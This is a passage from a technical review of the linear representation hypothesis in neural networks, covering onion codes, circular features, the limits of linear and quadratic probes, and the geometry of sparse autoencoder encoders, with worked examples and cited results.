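With many features, linear accessibility is much harder to achieve than linear representation. If at most $k$ features are present at once, the number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to $k$ when the decoder can use any method, but roughly with $k^2$ when each feature has to be readable by its own weighted sum. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to each weighted sum doesn't greatly increase the number of features a network can store.

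This limits what the threshold in the example can achieve. If a third feature also overlaps A by 0.2 and occurs with B, the weighted sum is 0.4 and the neuron gives a false alarm. The proof requires every feature to be read correctly for every possible combination of $k$ features, including those where all the interference has the same sign. Thresholds are more useful when such combinations are rare, as they were in the small networks.

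Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia. These networks stored the words linearly by design. But in a network with 800 dimensions, by the paper's test, a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. A linear probe's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network stores it nonlinearly.

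Interference also sometimes helped, because words that often occur together had overlapping directions. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word listed. In 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction, while a negative bias and a ReLU prevented false alarms in similar passages without it. The network computes only a weighted sum followed by a threshold, but to someone who measured only the output, "Beatles" would seem to have a gate that opens when related words are present.

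### Codes in which size selects the meaning

Some findings concern how networks store information. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single vector from step to step. Each network read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then had to repeat them.

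The smallest networks seemed to use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred, and a different size for each position. In a simplified version, the sequence a, b, c becomes

$$h = 1\,a + 0.1\,b + 0.01\,c.$$

The network outputs *a* first because it is the strongest symbol. It then removes *a* from the vector, which leaves *b* as the strongest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

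They tested it by trying to change one token in the stored sequence. In the simplified version, replacing b with d in second place means adding $0.1(d - b)$. They compared this with two linear alternatives, one in which each position has its own set of directions and one in which each pair of neighbouring tokens does. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the intended sequence.

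| Size of the vector | Separate directions per position | Separate directions per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion method also works on the large networks, which have separate directions for each position, so its success alone doesn't establish that a network uses an onion code. The case that the small networks use one also depends on the failure of the linear methods, and probes support it. For networks of size 64, neither a linear probe nor an ordinary nonlinear one could decode the whole sequence at once, while a probe that removed one token at a time was almost always right.

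Onion representations have one of Olah's two properties: features add, because the vector is a sum. They lack the other, that scaling up a feature gives a stronger version of the same feature, because making b ten times larger moves it from second place to first.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply by treating "b in second place" as a feature of its own, with the vector $0.1b$. That feature is either present or absent, and the whole vector is again a sum of features. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that even nonlinear codes can be seen as linear codes with "more exotic features". But "b in first place" and "b in second place" now share a direction, so any weighted sum that responds to the second responds ten times as strongly to the first. Olah considered adding a third criterion, that a linear function can approximately read each feature's intensity, and an onion code would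 fail it.

We don't know whether large language models use such codes. An onion is useful only for recalling items in order, and the larger GRUs didn't need one. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar because they have to fit so many features into the residual stream, but didn't test this. Normalisation wouldn't prevent it, since rescaling the whole vector leaves b a tenth the size of a. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a vector's length carries information about sentence structure in models with LayerNorm.

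### Circles and spokes

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for irreducible features, meaning ones that no rotation splits into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found days of the week and months of the year arranged in order around circles.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. They moved the model's position on the circle to a different day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday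 questions right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

These circles are evidence against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but they are consistent with features adding and scaling. Distance from the centre represents intensity, so each day is a ray from the centre, like a hue in the colour example. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this broader sense.

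It is less clear whether the circle is one feature. Olah suggested checking whether a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours in Mistral 7B. But in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° in Llama-3.1-8B, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by at most about a minute, while a step of the same length off the circle, from "late" to "early", changed it by 1.8 hours.

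Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. Steering around the ring at an early layer produced step-like changes, as if the activations were moving between stable regions. Two of their other results fit the linear hypothesis fairly well. When a prompt was evenly split between two days, activations stayed close to one day's ray but were 21% to 27% nearer the centre, much as Intensity as Scaling would predict if intensity here means confidence. They also took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, but subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius. The preceding text therefore added roughly the same vector to every day, so Composition as Addition held approximately.

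A circle can also appear when each item has its own one-dimensional feature. In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained on word lists, the months formed a circle because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. A circle also doesn't show how a model calculates. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does the addition with the same mechanism it uses for other sums.

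### The cylindrical hypothesis

Steering the same concept by the same amount can work on one prompt and fail on another. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (May 2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between concepts. They keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction but drop the assumption that independent concepts can lie at right angles, because a model has more concepts than dimensions.

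In this account, each prompt has an axis that runs from its current activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector averaged from many prompts usually has a component perpendicular to this axis. That component helps steering if it contains more of the target concept than of all other concepts combined, and hinders it otherwise. The helpful and unhelpful directions form sectors around the axis, which is why the geometry is described as a cylinder.

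Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they kept more of the sideways part, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also broke down sooner. They then compared pairs of prompts to see whether similar axes led to similar results. The correlation was −0.034, so the axis did not help predict how strongly a prompt needed steering. This is consistent with their theory that the sectors are unpredictable, but noisy measurements or any other cause that the axis doesn't capture could also explain it.

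The linear representation hypothesis doesn't need a broader definition to allow concept directions that aren't at right angles, because it already treats concepts as directions that add. Such directions conflict only with versions of the hypothesis in which each concept can be controlled independently. Olah's version doesn't require right angles, and under superposition the directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

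### How far the definition can stretch

A definition of linearity that fits every possible code would be useless. Suppose we treated each possible nine-token sequence in the GRU experiment as a separate feature, with the network's vector for that sequence as its direction. Every vector would then be one feature at strength 1, and the code would count as linear whatever the network did. But we would need about 20 trillion features, and knowing the vectors for some sequences would not help us predict the others.

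Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, similarly complain that most papers that mention the hypothesis rely on a hard-to-refute weak version, that some features are linear. The strong version, that all features are linear, is easy to refute with one counterexample. They argue that a claim about linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the feature and the dataset.

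Changing the definition of a feature is sometimes legitimate. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes could recover the black and white pieces in a model trained on the board game Othello only 62% to 75% of the time. When researchers instead probed for which pieces belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The new features were just as simple as the old ones and easier to read. Redefining the onion's features makes them neither simpler nor easier to read, so we should count the onion as a real exception to the hypothesis, though so far only in small networks.

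### Does a larger activation mean more of the property?

Many uses of the hypothesis also assume that the further an activation lies along a feature's direction, the more of the property is present. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states this assumption openly. Adding and scaling don't guarantee that it holds. In the example with overlapping features, the neuron outputs 0.70 both for A at full strength and for A at 0.8 with B present, so equal outputs can come from different amounts of A.

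Even without interference, a longer vector or a stronger activation can mean different things. For the weekdays, a longer vector seems to mean greater confidence, since being a Monday doesn't come in degrees. Weak activations can also mark related things, as they do for the Titanic neuron. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet might activate weakly for similar bridges or other landmarks in San Francisco. An activation at a fifth of the maximum would then indicate something related to the bridge rather than a lesser degree of the same concept.

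Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that code for presence from features that code for a value. A presence feature for the word "cat" only has to separate texts that contain the word from texts that don't, so differences among its high activations may mean nothing, whereas a value feature has to track a quantity. When they trained a small network to judge the relative positions of US cities, a linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training data with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

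Quantities in language models don't always have such an even scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found roughly logarithmic spacing for numbers, times and distances in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a logarithmic scale, the steps from 10 to 20 and from 100 to 200 are the same length, so a larger activation can mean a larger number without being proportional to it. As with the digit boundaries, the pattern was clearest in later layers, but Cacioli's interventions affected the models' judgements of magnitude more specifically in early layers.

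## What linear probes recover and miss

Claims about what a language model stores, whether on an even scale or a logarithmic one, rest mostly on linear probes. To build a probe for "this text is in French", a researcher runs French and non-French texts through a model, records the activation vector $x$ that each produces at some layer, and trains a small classifier on these vectors. The model itself doesn't change. The classifier computes a score

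$$s = w\cdot x + b,$$

and answers "French" when the score is positive. In logistic regression, the usual method, $1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the estimated probability of French, and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For a quantity such as an object's position, training instead minimises the squared error between the score and the true value, as in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). A text has one vector per token, and the simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages the scores over all of them.

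A linear probe uses the same formula as a neuron's pre-activation, so it can only draw one flat boundary. This suits a ramp or a single threshold, but not a property that holds only within a bounded range, needs two conditions at once, or depends on whether two quantities have the same sign.

### A good score for the wrong shape

Suppose a model stores two independent quantities, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For example, $x_1$ could measure how much a text is about money, and $x_2$ how much it resembles a contract, both compared with the average text. The property we want to detect holds only when both are positive, which happens in a quarter of texts.

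Always answering "no" is therefore right 75% of the time. The best flat boundary is $x_1 + x_2 = 0.95$, with "yes" above it. Exactly half the texts with that sum have the property. This boundary gives the right answer 87.5% of the time.

| Text $(x_1, x_2)$ | Has the property | Sum | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 2.0 | yes |
| (0.4, 0.4) | yes | 0.8 | no |
| (2.5, −1) | no | 1.5 | yes |
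| (0.1, −1) | no | −0.9 | no |

The probe makes two kinds of error, each in 6.25% of texts. It misses texts where both quantities are positive but small, and it gives false positives when one large positive quantity outweighs a negative one. Someone who trusted the probe would wrongly conclude that a text can make up for not being a contract by being mostly about money.

Researchers often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is perfect. The diagonal probe's AUROC for the two-condition property is 0.944.

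| Property | Most common answer | Best flat boundary | AUROC of a linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ is positive | 50% | 100% | 1.000 |
| $x_1$ is between −0.67 and 0.67 | 50% | 75% | 0.500 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive | 75% | 87.5% | 0.944 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign | 50% | 62.5% | 0.500 |

A boundary that cuts off one corner classifies the same-sign property with 62.5% accuracy, but logistic regression wouldn't find it. Weights pointing towards one corner fit the data exactly as well as weights pointing towards the opposite corner, so training settles halfway between them, at zero.

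These examples undermine two common inferences. A linear probe scores high on the two-condition property, although that property has no direction of its own. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) takes high accuracy from a linear probe as a sign that the model encodes the property as a direction. The same-sign property produces the largest possible gap between linear and nonlinear probes, although the model stores both quantities linearly. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* takes a large gap as a sign of a nonlinear representation.

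### Where the transition lies

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If four texts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, we can replace those scores with 101, 108, 127 and 164 without changing the AUROC. We therefore can't infer from a perfect AUROC at what score the property begins, or whether a text that scores 4 has twice as much of it as a text that scores 2.

Correlation also misses errors of scale, since a probe that predicts exactly half of every true value has a correlation of 1. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compares probes that estimate a model's expected reward during reinforcement learning. The linear probe had the highest correlation with the true values, 0.834, but a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units had the smallest average error, 0.117 compared with 0.124 for the linear probe. Which probe is better depends on whether we need to rank expected rewards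 or estimate their values.

A calibration plot shows some of what these summaries leave out. It groups examples by score and plots the share of each group that has the property. In the two-condition example, that share is zero for every sum below 0, then 28% at 0.5, 52% at 1, 84% at 2 and 97% at 3. The plot would reveal this abrupt start at 0, whereas logistic regression assumes a symmetric S-shaped curve that approaches zero gradually.

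When a probe predicts a quantity, we can plot the residuals (true minus predicted values) against the probe's score. If the quantity stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises, a straight-line fit leaves positive residuals at both ends and negative ones in the middle.

Neither plot shows how the property varies at right angles to the probe's direction. All texts with $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ get the same score, but the property holds only for those with $x_1 - x_2$ between −2 and 2. The errors behind the 84% depend on this difference, but they look like noise unless we plot them against it.

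Overlap between the two classes along a direction also matters for steering. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the steering direction. Braun suggests that the unreliable behaviours have nonlinear representations, although a weak or noisy linear signal would also produce more overlap.

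### Adding products

The simplest way to let a probe's boundary bend is to include products of pairs of entries. *WAQS* (2026) writes such a quadratic probe as

$$f(x) = x^\top W x + w\cdot x + b,$$

where the matrix $W$ holds a weight for each pair. The single product $x_1x_2$ solves the same-sign problem completely, since it is positive exactly when the signs match. It also has no fixed direction. The quickest way to raise the product is to move towards (2, 1) from the point (1, 2), but towards (−2, −1) from the point (−1, −2).

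*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a reason to try quadratic probes after linear ones. Two models can produce identical outputs while using different coordinates for their final activations, so a family of probes shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The paper proves that the only such families with a limited number of parameters are the polynomials up to a given degree. Linear probes are the degree 1 family, and quadratic probes are the next one, at degree 2.

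The drawback of a full quadratic probe is its size. For a vector with 4,096 entries, it has about 8.4 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Lee and Kondor therefore also used a restricted version whose quadratic part is a single product of two weighted sums, much like a gated neuron.

They first hid two random signs in 64-dimensional vectors and tested whether probes could tell if the signs matched. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time and a full quadratic probe 100%. The second task was to tell whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using real activations from three Pythia language models. They trained 30 linear probes on a grammatically annotated corpus, applied each to both words, and combined the 60 scores in different ways. The subjects and verbs always came from different sentences, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the sentence. The table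 gives the AUROC.

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Single product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic probe can compute everything the single product can, but it did worse on new examples because it overfitted. Its AUROC on the training data was at least 0.995. A nonlinear probe may therefore fail to beat a linear one just because it has too many parameters for the data.

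A linear probe can also do well on a label that is a product by definition. Lee and Kondor tested for cases where a model either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. A linear combination of two scores, one for the request's risk and one for refusal, reached 0.906, compared with 0.976 for their product. The linear version may have done well because some of the four combinations of risk and refusal were rare, which would make the label more like the two-condition property.

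### Controlling for a more powerful probe

A nonlinear probe may outperform a linear one because it computes the property itself from other information in the activations. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this as a reason for using linear probes. In its experiments, nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers carried the most information.

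One control is to train the same probe on random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a linear probe scores 90% on real labels and 60% on random ones, and a nonlinear probe scores 92% and 75%, the nonlinear probe is more accurate but less selective (17 points versus 30). *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses selectivity to compare linear and nonlinear probes that predict a word's dictionary form or its inflection, such as tense. The nonlinear probes were generally no more selective than the linear ones in English, and mostly slightly less selective in Chinese, German, French and Russian. Turkish was the exception, with nonlinear probes more selective in several model families.

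The amount of training data also matters. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear probes with two-layer networks using the F1 score, which is high only if a probe has few misses and few false alarms. On a dataset with 565 examples, the networks did worse than the linear probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another with 15,384 examples, they did better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. The datasets also covered different properties, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

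Training settings can also favour one type of probe over another. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), linear probes for whether an AI agent had read hidden malicious instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.897 for a nonlinear design. But all the probes trained with the same learning rate for ten passes through the data, and these settings may not suit the larger probes.

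### Is the signal for a false answer linear?

Two studies from 2026 differ on whether linear probes are enough to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers from language models. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read prepared factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets. A linear probe, trained by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, reached an average AUROC of 0.952. A network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 of the probe's AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

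This comparison is stronger evidence for a flat boundary than the linear probe's AUROC of 0.952, because a linear probe scores almost as high, 0.944, on the two-condition property. A nonlinear probe could reach 1 on that property.

Lee, Seo and Lim also explain why a linear signal can look nonlinear. Scoring answers only along the line between the average factual activation and the average hallucinated one gave 0.834. Activations vary a lot in some directions for reasons unrelated to truth, and good linear weights discount those directions. Finding such weights requires estimating how thousands of entries vary together, which is difficult with a few thousand examples. A method that stabilises this estimate reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap to 0.952 while keeping the boundary flat.

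They also found that a linear classifier fell to chance when they removed the direction between the two class averages, but a nonlinear pattern could remain. Logistic regression has nothing to learn once both classes have the same average, so the classifier would fall to chance with any signal.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested three smaller models on answers the models had written themselves. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and the probe had to predict whether that label was right. Each label followed correct and incorrect answers equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a feature of wrong answers, such as their tendency to be longer. With 643,000 to 1.22 million training examples, a small network with three hidden layers beat the best linear probe in all three models.

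| Model | Linear AUROC | Network AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.711 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.632 | 0.732 |

Poor estimates of how the entries vary together don't explain this gap. For Llama, increasing the training data from 20,000 examples to the full set raised the linear probe's AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610, but stabilising the estimate further added at most 0.010. The networks also had the highest AUROC in five of six cases on two datasets they hadn't trained on. The exception was Qwen on a dataset about obscure topics, where scoring along the line between the two averages reached 0.672 and the network reached 0.573.

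But the label depends on whether the answer's correctness and the added word have the same sign. If a model stored only these two features, along separate directions, a linear probe would score about 0.5, while a network probe could combine them. The linear scores of 0.61 to 0.71 suggest that the models had partly computed the match. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be computing the rest of it. So the gap doesn't show that correctness itself has a nonlinear representation, and the two studies can both be right.

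Neither result settles how models represent their own errors in general. In a small test by Lee, Seo and Lim, the direction they had found using prepared answers scored 0.477, about chance, on answers the model had generated.

### Single neurons as detectors

A probe can also use only one or a few neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear probes limited to $k$ neurons to look for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. In one method, they shortlisted the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the feature, then retrained the probe repeatedly, each time keeping only the neurons with the largest weights. With $k=1$, the probe applies a cutoff to a single neuron's activation.

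In the early layers, they found many features, such as the compound "social security", spread over several neurons that each also responded to unrelated phrases. The middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader contexts, such as Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but some features didn't follow this pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues judged how closely a neuron matched a feature by its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, and its recall, the share of true cases on which it fires. A neuron for French nouns would have high precision but low recall as a detector of French. These numbers don't determine the shape of the response. As detectors of "$x_1$ is positive", a neuron with a second condition, which fires when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, and a neuron with a high threshold, which fires when $x_1$ is above 0.67, both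 have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

The choice of texts also affects the result. If the texts without the feature "politician" are all about people outside politics, a neuron that responds to any political content will look like a politician neuron.

All of these probes need labelled examples. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open-weight models could detect harmful text without labelled examples. An AI agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons. They generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But on a property like the money-and-contracts one, the right gated neuron could beat any linear probe that reads the neuron's own input, because the neuron can require both conditions.

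## What sparse autoencoders assume about the shape of a feature

A probe requires researchers to name and label a feature first. To find features without doing so, they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry gets a strength for every text, and that strength is usually zero. Researchers interpret an entry much as they interpret a neuron, by looking at the texts that give it the highest strength. But the formula for these strengths limits which features a single entry can match.

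### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of strengths $z$, one for each dictionary entry, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

$$z = g(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c.$$

Each row of $W$ holds one entry's encoder weights, and $g$ is a nonlinear function that sets most strengths to zero. Each column of $D$ is the vector one entry contributes. The decoder scales these vectors by their strengths and adds them up, as the model does under the linear representation hypothesis. The encoder is an ordinary layer of neurons, each with its own tuning.

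The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 entries on activations of 4,096 numbers. In some of these SAEs, only 64 entries could be active at once.

In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the strengths, which can't be negative here, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the dictionary contains "in French" at (1, 0), "about money" at (0, 1) and "French banking" at (0.6, 0.8). The first two entries together reconstruct the activation exactly with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. The third reconstructs it exactly on its own with a strength of 1. The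 penalty therefore favours "French banking", whether or not the model represents French banking as a separate feature.

### What happens to weak instances

Early SAEs for language models used ReLU for $g$. In 2024, researchers proposed several replacements, including gated, JumpReLU and TopK activations. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) showed that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each follow from a different way of penalizing feature activations.

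Suppose an entry's pre-activation is $u$, and we want a strength $v \ge 0$ that is close to $u$, subject to a penalty on $v$. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per unit of strength, we minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}(v-u)^2 + \lambda v$, and the best choice is $v = u - \lambda$, or zero if that is negative. This is a ReLU with its threshold at $\lambda$. If the penalty is instead a flat $\lambda$ for any strength above zero, shrinking $v$ to a smaller positive value adds error without reducing the penalty. The best choice is therefore either $v = u$, with a penalty of $\lambda$, or $v = 0$, with an error of $u^2/2$. Keeping $v = u$ is better when $u$ is above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, which gives JumpReLU.

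| Pre-activation | ReLU with threshold 1 | JumpReLU with threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

ReLU subtracts the same amount from every instance of a feature, which distorts the weak ones most. With a threshold of 1, pre-activations of 3 and 1.5 become strengths of 2 and 0.5, so a twofold difference becomes a fourfold one. Lengthening the entry's decoder vector can't fix this, because it scales both strengths by the same factor. JumpReLU preserves the ratio, but it never outputs a strength between 0 and 1, so an instance just below the threshold is recorded as 0. If the model stores a feature in fine gradations down to zero, both encoders miss the lower part of the scale, and JumpReLU makes the loss look like a sharp boundary in the feature itself.

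TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations, provided they are positive, and sets the rest to zero, so it has no fixed threshold. With $k = 2$, an entry with a pre-activation of 1.01 stays active if the others are 3 and 0.4, but not if they are 3 and 2. Whether a weak instance of a feature keeps its entry active therefore depends on what else is in the text.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined a TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 40 active entries per token in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026). One entry responded to an "s" near the start of a token, but it was inactive for 682 tokens that begin with "s". For 306 of them, an entry for fragments containing "st" was active instead. They found that in TopK SAEs, an entry that misses tokens in this way usually has a positive pre-activation, but other entries have larger ones.

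### Half-spaces and wedges

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out where in activation space an entry can be active. A ReLU entry is active in a half-space, like any ReLU neuron. A JumpReLU entry is too, because JumpReLU changes how strongly an entry is active, but not where.

TopK entries have regions of a different shape, made up of wedges with their tips at the origin if we ignore biases. Doubling an activation vector doubles every pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged, so an entry that is active at one point is also active at every point further out in the same direction. For example, if $k = 1$ and four entries have weights pointing right, left, up and down, the first is active at any distance from the origin within 45° of the rightward direction.

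An entry can respond to one concept and nothing else only if the concept fits a region whose shape depends on the type of autoencoder. For ReLU and JumpReLU, a flat boundary must separate the concept from everything else, while for TopK the concept must have its own range of angles. Hindupur and colleagues doubt that all concepts meet these conditions, and cite the onion and circular features as evidence. They also point out that some concepts take up more dimensions than others, which is a difficulty for TopK because it uses the same number of active entries for every input.

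### An encoder that measures distance

They therefore designed an SAE called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each entry has a prototype $p_i$, a point in activation space, and gets the score

$$s_i = -\lambda\|x - p_i\|^2,$$

which is highest when the input is at the prototype. A function called sparsemax then subtracts the same number from all the scores and sets any negative results to zero. It chooses that number so that the resulting strengths add up to 1. Scores of −0.1, −0.3 and −2, for example, become strengths of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A larger $\lambda$ spreads the scores further apart and leaves fewer entries active.

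With prototypes at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and $\lambda = 1$, the strengths are as follows.

| Input | Entry at 0 | Entry at 1 | Entry at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle entry fits the prototype view well, because it has one best input and its strength falls gradually and equally on both sides. The entry at 2 doesn't, because nothing competes with it further out. Its response rises steadily from 1 to 2 and then stays level for all larger inputs. A SpaDE entry therefore measures whether its prototype is closer to the input than the others are, not whether it is close in absolute terms.

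The entries are also more like ordinary units than the squared distance suggests. When we compare two prototypes, the $\|x\|^2$ in the distance identity cancels, leaving only a dot product and a constant. Hindupur and colleagues prove that each SpaDE entry is exactly a ReLU unit whose weights and bias depend on which entries are active.

### Where prototypes help

In the first test of SpaDE, Hindupur and colleagues placed six round clusters of points on a plane, 60° apart around the origin and alternately at distances of 1 and 3, and treated each cluster as a concept. The three inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer three, so any half-space that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster. The researchers scored entries by F1, where 1 is perfect.

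ReLU and JumpReLU entries reached an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but never got above 0.5 for an inner one, while SpaDE reached 1 for both. The geometry allows a score higher than 0.5 for an inner cluster, because a half-space can cover it and just one outer cluster, which would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. TopK also did worse than its geometry allows. Its entries scored only moderately on both kinds of cluster, even though each cluster had its own range of angles.

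A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, respectively. TopK reconstructed a cluster with less than 20% error only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other three SAEs could use more entries for clusters with more dimensions, and kept the error below 20% for nearly all of them.

Hindupur and colleagues then tested the SAEs on activations from small two-layer transformers, which they had trained on an artificial language with an English-like grammar. They looked for entries that matched the parts of speech. SpaDE's best entries had an F1 of 1, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. If anything, the comparison favored the other SAEs, because the researchers reported the other SAEs' best results over many settings but kept the SpaDE settings that had worked on the artificial clusters.

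The last test used DINOv2, a vision model, and photographs from ten classes. SpaDE's entries had the highest F1 scores overall, including a perfect 1 for tench (a fish), English springers, French horns and gas pumps.

These experiments are a good reason not to reject the prototype view altogether, because SpaDE's distance-based encoder found single entries for concepts that half-space encoders missed. However, the experiments don't show that the network's own neurons have prototypes. An SAE is a separate network, and SpaDE's success depends on where the activations lie, and here they formed fairly distinct clusters.

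Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the tests also suited prototypes because each example belonged to only one of the concepts. A passage of ordinary text can be in French, about money and sarcastic at once. The SAEs for DINOv2 also had only 200 entries for activations of 768 numbers, whereas most SAEs have more entries than there are numbers in each activation.

### Several half-spaces together

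Half-spaces can also isolate a surrounded concept if we combine them. For example, the inner cluster at (1, 0) has outer neighbours at (1.5, 2.6) and (1.5, −2.6). One half-space can contain the inner cluster and its upper neighbour, and another can contain the inner cluster and its lower neighbour, so that only the inner cluster lies in both.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a concept can be detected by requiring several entries to be active at once if its convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it, contains no other examples. This fails for a concept that forms a ring around another one, because any overlap of half-spaces that covers the ring also covers the middle. In a similar arrangement of clusters, the best single ReLU entry for a surrounded concept had an F1 of 0.405, and requiring seven chosen entries to be active together raised this to 0.887. With TopK,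 requiring three entries raised F1 from 0.441 to 0.958.

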